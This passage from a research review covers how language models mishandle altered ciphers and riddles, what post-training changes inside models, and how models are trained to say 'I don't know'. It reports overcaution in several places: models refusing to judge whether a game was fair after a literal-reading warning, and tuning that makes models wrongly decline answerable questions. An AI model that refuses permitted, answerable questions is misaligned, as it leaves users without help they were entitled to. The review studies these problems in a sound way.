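With rarer shifts, the coded text had even less influence on the output. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 (the one Julius Caesar used) and 2% with a shift of 2. Given a message with a shift of 10 about a university professor who had founded a newspaper, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the formula because when a model can barely read the code, P(input | output) is about the same for every sentence, so the most familiar text gets the highest probability.

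### Other explanations for the cipher errors

Models read tokens rather than letters, but an inability to spell probably doesn't explain their failures at ciphers. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token, and both got more than 99% right. The medium-probability sentences also matched the high-probability ones in letters and tokens. The effect was also large for reversing word order and swapping articles, which don't require spelling.

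The rarity of the task explains the poor results for a shift of 2, which is no harder than a shift of 3 but much less common online. It can't explain the difference between 51% and 13%, since every message in that comparison used rot-13. The probability of the coded text can't explain the difference either, because the researchers used GPT-2 to check that the three sets of coded messages were about equally probable. They couldn't separate the effects of input and answer probability as well in the article-swapping task, where the input closely resembles the answer.

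A model might also assume that an odd sentence contains a typing error and correct it. McCoy and colleagues point out that this habit is useful when the text does contain an error. Their cipher prompts did not rule out this explanation, but later experiments with altered puzzles tested it directly.

All of these models had already gone through post-training. The researchers studied the influence of pretraining because it is much longer than post-training, and they did not compare GPT-4 with its base version. Their results show that the effect remained after OpenAI's post-training, but not whether post-training had weakened it.

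### Training for reasoning

The same researchers repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) to find out whether reinforcement learning for reasoning removes the effect.

On rot-13, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It was much more accurate than GPT-4 at both ends, but its gap was larger, at 45 percentage points compared with 38. Accuracy also depended on the probability of the answer in the other three tasks, Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal.

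OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported its length in tokens. In all four tasks, the model tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely. Even with the extra reasoning, it was less accurate than in the easier cases.

The effect of task rarity shrank much more. GPT-4 formed the correct word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used far more tokens for the rarer cipher, but about the same number for the common and rare versions of the other three tasks. When the tasks were harder, it was again less accurate on the rare versions. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list less accurately in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

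McCoy and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may favour likely text while writing its reasoning, as other language models do, or it may favour likely answers when choosing between lines of reasoning. Longer reasoning alone would not remove either cause.

### Riddles without the trick

The cipher results for o1-preview are two years old, but Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found a related error in models from 2026. For *The Riddle Riddle*, they collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick.

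| Original riddle | Original answer | Change | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday | His horse is called Sunday | He leaves on Monday | Monday is one night after Sunday |
| Two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each | They are a grandfather, father and son | They catch four fish | There are four people |
| A man wins a bet that his dog can jump higher than a house | Houses can't jump | The bet is about a neighbour's fence | The dog can jump higher than the fence |
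| Which door is safest: fire, an assassin or a lion unfed for three years? | The lion's, because it has starved | The first room is empty, and the lion has been unfed for three days | The empty room |

Nine models answered every riddle ten times. They got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. One hundred adults, who answered six riddles each, got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered versions. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8% of their answers relied on a trick that the question no longer needed.

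To see whether the models had memorized the originals, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model reproduced almost exactly, along with its accuracy.

| Model | Reproduced almost exactly | Correct, originals | Correct, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
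| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

When a model's score for reciting a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. This is hard to explain by bad wording alone in the altered riddles, which should have affected memorized and unfamiliar riddles alike.

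Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but its score fell only 10 points on the altered versions, while Opus's fell 63. Memorizing a riddle therefore doesn't force a model to repeat the old answer. The experiment can't show why the two models differ, because their companies' training differs in many undisclosed ways.

People have good reason to expect a trick when a question is phrased as a riddle, and the models may have made the same inference. Fascendini and colleagues consider this objection and reply that the models still failed to check whether the content called for a trick. The wording of some questions strengthens the objection, since asking "How is this possible?" about a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday suggests that something needs explaining. However, the researchers accepted unintended answers if they resolved the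 question logically, and the human participants did much better with the same wording.

### Reasoning modes and explicit warnings

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used a reasoning mode, so their results don't show whether reasoning would have helped. Earlier experiments gave mixed results. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the variations, compared with 29.5% for GPT-4o. It solved 48 that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%. These comparisons are between different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

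Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested some models with reasoning switched on and off, using 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the models were correcting what looked like typing errors. They added a warning that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning.

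| Model | Originals | Altered | Originals, with warning | Altered, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 86.1% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 86.2% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 80.0% | 25.1% | 79.2% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 77.3% | 26.8% | 72.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on | 81.9% | 23.8% | 79.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning off | 73.7% | 21.4% | 61.8% | 27.5% |
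| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 20.9% | 44.4% | 31.9% |

Reasoning made almost no difference on the altered problems. With the warning, o1 recovered 11 of the 56 points it had lost to the alterations, and DeepSeek-R1 recovered 4 of 64. If the models assumed the alterations were typing errors, that could explain the points they recovered, but it could explain the rest of the drop only if they ignored the warning.

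When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five small open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions, the models' accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points. These gains are a better guide than the scores. Qwen2.5 7B's score of 49.7% before the new instructions would put it well above GPT-4o, which suggests that the team scored the two groups of models differently.

Reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an altered version of Fibonacci's puzzle about a growing rabbit population, in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A model without reasoning correctly concluded that the population would stay constant. The reasoning model decided the literal reading was trivial, took the rabbits to be only temporarily infertile, and answered with the usual Fibonacci growth.

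The models in these three comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. *The Riddle Riddle* is better evidence that the error persisted into 2026, but developers have since replaced even the newest models it tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score also suggests that at least one developer had already reduced the problem considerably.

### Why the models rarely decline

Training a model to decline when it is unsure works only if it is unsure about the answers it gets wrong. When a model guesses an unknown birthday, no single date gets much probability, but in the calculation for "chanted" the wrong word gets 69%, enough to pass a confidence threshold of 50%. If a model has seen a riddle hundreds of times, the probability of the old answer could be much higher, and a system that withholds low-confidence answers would then give the wrong answer. This account is inferred from the kinds of error the models made,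 without measuring their confidence.

These questions also lack most of the clues that teach a model to decline, because an altered riddle has an easy answer and no false premise or missing fact. Models often missed such clues even when they were present. Yan and colleagues included 32 text problems with no solution, such as finding the ball with a different weight using an inaccurate balance. Many leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, recognized fewer than 10% of the unsolvable cases.

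The prompt can also discourage models from declining. Fascendini and colleagues asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation, which left models little room to express doubt. They excluded only 87 of the 5,400 responses (1.6%) for a missing answer or an unclear type of reasoning.

The warning that Yan and colleagues added made some models more cautious on the unaltered problems, which did not call for it. Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on those problems fell by more than 37 points. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by questioning the definition of "fairness" and refusing to say whether a game was fair.

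For a task such as a cipher, checking the answer is more reliable than asking how confident the model is. A program that encodes "changed" in rot-13 gets "punatrq", which doesn't match the "punagrq" in the message, so the system could try again or decline. McCoy and colleagues likewise suggest adding components that run code and make no probabilistic judgements. An altered riddle has no such mechanical check, so the model itself has to detect the new wording.

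## What post-training changes inside a model

A model that answers an altered riddle with the original punchline is repeating text from pretraining, despite all its later training. This may be because post-training changes little of the base model, and some evidence supports that explanation. Reinforcement learning mainly makes some of a model's existing responses more likely and others less likely, and it leaves most of the weights almost unchanged. But post-training can also greatly change what a model outputs. At least one commercial model has a mechanism, probably produced by post-training, that makes it decline questions by default.

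### The penalty on departing from the starting model

The objective for reinforcement learning given earlier subtracts a penalty, β · KL, from the score of a response. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a given prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where π₀(y) is the probability of response y in the starting model, π(y) is its probability in the new model, and the sum runs over all possible responses. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

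Suppose a model can respond to a birthday question in only two ways, with a date or with "I don't know", and the starting model gives a date 90% of the time. If training reduces this to 50%, the divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

If the starting model had declined only 0.1% of the time, moving to the same even split would give a divergence of 2.76. The penalty is therefore much higher for making a rare response common than for making a fairly common response more common.

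The best trade-off between score and penalty has a standard solution:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its score R, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows this for the birthday question, where "I don't know" scores 1 and a date scores 0.

| Probability of "I don't know" in the starting model | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
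|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 99.96% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a weak penalty (a small β), training can make even a rare response the usual one, but a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score.

Real models rarely assign a response a probability of exactly zero. However, even without a penalty, reinforcement learning also favours responses the model already tends to give, because it can score only what the model produces. A response with a probability of 0.1% turns up about once in 1,000 attempts, and training cannot reward it until it appears.

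### Strengthening or weakening a behaviour before training

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting model matters in reinforcement learning. They tried to teach four of Alibaba's Qwen models to produce the film line that compares life to a box of chocolates. They first made two altered copies of each model. They trained one copy on film quotes, 20% of which were the target line, to strengthen the behaviour, and weakened it in the other by training that copy to make the line as improbable as possible. They then trained all three versions with reinforcement learning, rewarding only responses that contained the exact line.

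The table shows how often each version produced the line before and after reinforcement learning, out of 10,000 attempts.

| Model | Strengthened | Unaltered | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

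Whether a model learned to produce the line depended more on its starting probability of doing so than on its size. Unaltered Qwen3-8B, the largest model, never produced the line, so it never received a reward and learned nothing. Unaltered Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 training steps, but eventually learned the line because it had produced it often enough at the start. Every strengthened model learned it, including the smallest.

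The result was similar for a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts, and training that rewarded only correct final answers raised this to 10.2%. When Clay and colleagues first used further training to strengthen the correct answer, the same reward raised the rate to 85.9%.

But when the reward also covered five intermediate steps of the solution, the unaltered model reached 92.2%. Some of its solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a very unlikely behaviour common if partial progress is rewarded. The weakened model received more and more partial credit but never reached the correct answer.

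These were small, artificial tasks, and the researchers had to know the steps of the solution to reward each one. Declining is harder to reward this way because there is no obvious partial credit for almost saying "I don't know". If the results carry over, a model must already decline sometimes before reinforcement learning can make it decline often. Instruction tuning can get it to that point.

Clay and colleagues also trained models with random rewards, which contain no information about whether an answer is right. On a narrow set of 100 maths prompts, this improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already strong in maths. The same kind of training reduced an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model's score on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths, from 86% to about 32%. The researchers argue that a model's most common responses receive the most rewards by chance, so training reinforces whatever the model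 already tends to do. This helps if those responses are usually right. By the same logic, a poorly designed reward could reinforce a habit of guessing even if it doesn't specifically favour guessing.

### How many weights change

A more direct way to see how much of the starting model remains is to compare the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this for publicly released models before and after training. They calculated the share of weights that stayed the same,

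1 − (number of weights that changed) / (total number of weights),

and counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001.

Reinforcement learning and preference training, which the paper groups together, left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. Instruction tuning changed far more, leaving only 6% to 15% of the weights the same.

| Model | Training | KL penalty | Weights unchanged |
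|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Preference training (DPO) | Yes | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Preference training (DPO) | Yes | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Preference training (SimPO) | No | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Yes | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Yes | 68.5% |
| Eurus 2 7B | Reinforcement learning (PRIME) | No | 77.0% |

Most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights stayed the same through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so this result does not depend on earlier instruction tuning.

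The changed weights were spread across the model, with a similar share in nearly every layer except the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. To find out whether the other weights mattered for training, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, this time updating only the weights that had changed before. The resulting models matched those from the original runs to within 0.0001 on every weight and had slightly higher average test scores.

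Training without a KL penalty changes similarly few weights, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that the penalty had little effect on the number. They attribute the small changes mainly to the training text. In reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on responses it has just produced, which need only small adjustments to its probabilities. Instruction tuning often uses text quite different from what the model would have written.

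Rounding may also explain why some weights appear unchanged. The models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a smaller adjustment can disappear when the developer saves the model. Instruction-tuned models are rounded in the same way, but developers often train them with larger steps, which are less likely to disappear. The figures are therefore better evidence that most changes were tiny than that most weights played no part.

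The number of changed weights also predicts changes in behaviour poorly. In the tests of Tülu 3 8B described earlier, DPO made the model decline more unanswerable questions, although it changed only about 19% of the weights. Instruction tuning, which typically changes most of the weights, had made almost no difference to how often the model declined.

### Where base and chat models choose different words

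Early comparisons of outputs also suggested that post-training changes little. In 2023, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues took answers written by chat models and checked which token the base version would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text. At most positions, both versions ranked the same token first. Many of the differences were in stylistic tokens, such as linking phrases and safety disclaimers. They also found that a base model could perform about as well as some tuned versions with as few as three well-chosen examples in its prompt. They concluded that post-training mainly teaches a style of response, while the knowledge comes from pretraining.

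This method tends to produce agreement because the base model is given the start of the chat model's answer. Suppose a chat model begins a 100-token response with "I'm afraid I have no record of", where the base model would have begun with a date. After those words, both models are likely to continue in much the same way. They might disagree on only three of the 100 tokens, even though the base model would have invented an answer on its own instead of declining.

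Safety training seems to have its largest effect at the start of a response. In 2024, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their base versions at each token of responses to harmful requests. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

The first token also predicts well whether a model will decline an unanswerable question. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten instruction-tuned open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each response began, they compared the model's most likely token for starting an answer with its most likely token for starting an admission of ignorance. The more likely of the two matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. A chat model that differs from its base model in only a few tokens can therefore still differ in whether it answers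 a question.

### Larger shifts in what models output

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a change that grows with each stage of post-training. They asked models to make random choices with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Each model made 200 separate choices per task. The researchers then measured the gap between the target probabilities p and the observed frequencies q by their total variation distance,

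TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|.

A model that always chose A in this example would have a distance of 0.3. A perfect match would have a distance of 0.

The average distance across five tasks for OLMo 2, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, increased at every stage.

| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.321 |
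| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

The base model was not very accurate either, but post-training made it concentrate more and more on a single choice. Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. Mistral's developers say the tuned version had no RLHF, so preference training cannot be the only cause.

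Further training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder was made by pretraining the base model on trillions more tokens, without instructions, and the distance fell slightly, from 0.203 to 0.168. The instruction-tuned version's distance was 0.540.

Jang and colleagues then varied the size of the change directly. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of the tuned model and added a multiple of the difference back to the base model:

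θ = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base).

The model is the base model at α = 0 and the tuned model at α = 1. For OLMo 2's instruction tuning, the distance rose from 0.24 at α = 0 to 0.32 at α = 1, and to 0.41 at α = 1.25, which exaggerates the change from tuning. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so a difference in prompt format alone is unlikely to explain the original comparison.

The tuned models still had the information they needed. GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52 when it made choices one at a time but 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single response. Post-training seems to have changed what a model has learned less than how it uses that knowledge to answer.

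A similar collapse on factual questions would make guesses harder to spot. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a clear sign that it was guessing. If post-training had moved nearly all the probability to one of those dates, the model would have given the same wrong answer nearly every time. Jang and colleagues did not test factual recall, and they directly compared base and tuned models only at 7 to 8 billion parameters. But their result fits the overconfidence that other researchers measured after preference training.

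Zhicheng Lin rejects the idea that post-training is a detachable layer. He argues that there is no neutral model underneath to recover, because pretraining text already has its own norms, omissions and biases. He did not test this experimentally. He also rejects the view that whatever post-training adds is permanent, since the censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights proved partly editable.

The measurements are compatible with this view. Reinforcement learning leaves most weights nearly unchanged, and base and chat models usually choose the same next token. But the changed weights are spread through the whole model, so the change may not be easy to separate out, and the few tokens that differ can determine whether the model answers or refuses.

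### The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024, to see what determines whether it answers. They had access to the model's weights.

A post-trained model continued the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt lacked the usual markers of a conversation. When asked in the normal chat format which sport Michael Batkin plays, the same model, with the same weights, apologized and said it could not find a record of him. The model still tended to complete the sentence with a plausible sport after post-training, but in a conversation it could also decline to answer.

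To trace how the model arrived at that response, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes its role hard to interpret. The second network instead uses 30 million "features", many of which are active only for a recognizable concept, such as a sport or a particular person. The researchers mapped how these features activate or suppress one another for a given prompt, then tested the map by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

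In the Batkin question, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them and led the model to apologise. The conversation format activated the "can't answer" features, so the model apparently declined by default. Features for unknown names strengthened the "can't answer" features. The unknown-name features also seemed to be active by default whenever a name appeared.

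When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated others that represent known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". On this account, the model declines unless it recognizes the name, so it does not need to detect that a name is unfamiliar.

The same mechanism can produce an invented answer when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Features for known people and answers were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Jordan, and inactive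 for Batson.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly.

| Question | Normal response | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" features | Names an apparently random sport, in some cases chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes responds with a word of doubt, such as "Hypothetical" |
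| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Still does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Suppress "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy result is the most informative about why models guess. Reducing the familiarity signal was enough to turn a wrong answer into a refusal, so the model was able to decline the question. It answered because it relied on familiarity with Karpathy in place of knowledge of his papers. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model has any deeper awareness of its own knowledge or only guesses plausibly at what it is likely to know.

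If a post-trained model uses its familiarity with a subject to decide whether to answer, that could help explain why it declines some obscure questions but still invents details about well-known subjects. For example, it could invent a date for a famous scientist's minor lecture that its training text never mentioned.

### What was there before post-training

The signal for familiar names probably comes from pretraining. Lindsey and colleagues build on work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features for known and unknown entities, such as people, films and cities, in base versions of Google's open Gemma 2 models. When Ferrando and colleagues adjusted the same features in the chat version, they changed whether it declined to answer. They interpret this to mean that post-training reused a signal the base model already had.

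Lindsey and colleagues suggest that safety refusals develop in a similar way. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for particular dangers were active mostly on text like that used in pretraining. These fed into general "harmful request" features, which were active mostly in conversations. When they trained their replacement network on pretraining text alone, it had very few refusal features. They propose that the model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining and that post-training connects them to a common response.

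Together with the experiments on film quotes, this suggests that post-training works largely by connecting and reweighting what pretraining produced. This reuse has a drawback for declining. Although a signal for whether a name is familiar can help a base model predict text, pretraining doesn't require that signal to indicate whether the model can answer a particular question about the person.

### How far the circuit study can be trusted

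Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as success cases, because their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it revealed only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement network does not reproduce the original exactly, so its map of connections is a set of hypotheses. The researchers tested these on the original model, but they had to strengthen or suppress features far beyond their normal levels to change the answers. Such large changes could have effects that do not occur in normal use. Because they needed these changes, and because they failed to make the model decline the Jordan question, they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

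The published account of the mechanism is also based on only a handful of names and one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It does not compare the model with its base version, a comparison that would have shown directly which connections post-training added. The best evidence that post-training was responsible is indirect. The "can't answer" features depend on the conversation format, and the model guessed a sport when that format was absent.

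### Pressure to answer and late corrections

The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues cover more models and suggest another reason that a model may fail to decline. They used three sets of questions, including some with no definitive answer and others whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information. To measure each model's preference before it produced a response, they calculated

Δ = (score of the best token for starting an answer) − (score of the best token for declining).

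The model should answer if Δ is positive and decline if it is negative. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had some information about which questions were unanswerable. But Δ was zero or above for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the final score, so the researchers could divide Δ into contributions from individual components. These components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the blocks that process information at each position. To find which components mattered, the researchers gave each one a trainable gate that could reduce its output. About 5% of the components in a typical model affected Δ.

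The components that favoured answering were concentrated in earlier layers than those that favoured declining. Even when a model declined, its tendency to answer grew through the first 80% of its layers before later ones reversed it. When a model wrongly answered, this correction was too weak or came too late.

This seems to be the reverse of what happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining was the default and familiar names overrode it. Both accounts may be right, because they concern different models and mostly different questions. Haiku had to distinguish people it had information about from people it didn't, while many of the questions in the newer study required a model to detect that a text was missing something. In both cases, a model could contain a signal in favour of declining and still answer.

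Strengthening the components that favoured declining reduced answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but it also increased the share of answerable questions that the models wrongly declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models therefore became more cautious in general without getting much better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small, separate network to classify questions as answerable or unanswerable, using the contributions of the selected components. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a rule that used the same information but checked only whether Δ was positive. It also reduced wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Some of the information needed to decline correctly was therefore present in the models but lost when the contributions were added together.

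When the researchers removed the components classified as favouring answering, the models mostly switched from declining to answering, the opposite of what the classification suggests. Components are classified by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, so removing this group also removed information that the models used to tell the questions apart. The components that favour answering and those that favour declining are better understood as part of a system for distinguishing the questions than as simple controls that push a model toward answering or declining.

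Nguyen and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results do not show whether the late corrections came from post-training or were already present in the base models. They also did not examine wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer, such as the question about Karpathy's papers.

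## Training a model to say "I don't know"

Post-training usually changes how often a model declines only as a side effect of other goals. Developers can also train a model specifically to say "I don't know", by including that answer in the example responses or by rewarding it in reinforcement learning. Either approach can sharply reduce wrong answers, but it can also make the model decline questions it could have answered, and the behavior often carries over poorly to other kinds of questions.

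### R-Tuning

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described an early method that researchers still use as a baseline. They gave a model the questions from its own instruction-tuning data and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then added "I am sure" to the examples the model got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong, and tuned the model on these examples. The examples keep the correct answer, so they teach the model to hedge. A variant teaches it to decline by replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

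The researchers tuned three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and tested them on questions that contradicted common sense or mentioned invented concepts. The models refused 87% to 99% of these questions. After ordinary instruction tuning, the same models refused only 1% to 35%, even though the prompt explicitly allowed them to refuse. These tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

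Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. On new subjects, their method, R-Tuning, usually but not always did better than ordinary tuning. One test measured whether a model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On factual questions from unfamiliar subjects, R-Tuning raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 78.1 to 74.6.

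### Labels that don't match what a model knows

An instruction-tuning example that gives the correct answer to a question the model knows nothing about may teach the model to invent specific answers to unfamiliar questions. An example that pairs "I don't know" with a question the model can answer may teach it to decline familiar questions too. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), tuning a model to decline can cause either problem. The paper proposes basing the labels on the model's internal beliefs.

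Testing a model once per question produces both kinds of bad label. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the recipe will mark it as unknown 40% of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing will guess correctly 25% of the time, and the recipe will then mark the question as known.

More attempts help only if the cut-off for counting a question as known is sensible. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) marked a question as unknown if none of 256 attempts was right. By this rule, a question a model gets right only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as known (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶), so tuning would usually teach the model to answer it.

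Wei and colleagues used these labels for their own version of R-Tuning, in which "I don't know" replaced the answer. To compare it with other methods, they trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them without search results on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the averages, with the declined share calculated as the remainder.

| Further training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Declined | Wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: correct | Declined | Wrong |
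|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 15.9% | 61.4% |
| Instruction tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 0.0% | 75.2% | 21.3% | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 46.6% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 78.9% | 11.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, declining scored as an error | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 0.8% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, declining scored separately (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 68.5% | 12.9% |

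Tuning on correct answers alone stopped both models from declining and made them less accurate, which suggests they learned to answer without gaining the knowledge to do so. R-Tuning greatly reduced wrong answers, but it also eliminated more than half of Qwen's correct ones.

Labels can also become outdated, because training changes what a model can answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) defines known questions as those the model answered correctly before tuning, and treats declining as the correct response to all others. If the model learns the answer to one of those other questions during tuning, declining is still labeled correct.

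### Abstain-R1

For *Abstain-R1*, researchers at the University of Minnesota trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. One example problem defines x and asks for x² + y. A good response declines and points out that y is undefined.

The researchers first instruction-tuned the model on about 4,600 examples, which paired questions from AbstentionBench with responses written by DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. A response earned 1 point if it followed the required format, plus a reward that depended on the type of question.

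| Response | Reward if answerable | Reward if unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" without the right explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A separate model decided whether the explanation matched a reference.

This scheme rewards a model for noticing a flaw in the question, but not for admitting its own ignorance. If a problem has an answer that the model can't find, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. Suppose the model thinks a problem has a probability u of being unanswerable and has no chance of solving it otherwise. Declining with the right explanation then has an expected reward of

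u × 1 + (1 − u) × (−1) = 2u − 1,

while guessing earns 0. The model should decline only if u is above 50%. If it can't explain the flaw, the reward for declining correctly falls to 0.3 and the threshold rises to 77%.

The table compares the model before and after this training.

| Test | Correct, answerable questions | Declined, answerable questions | Declined, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
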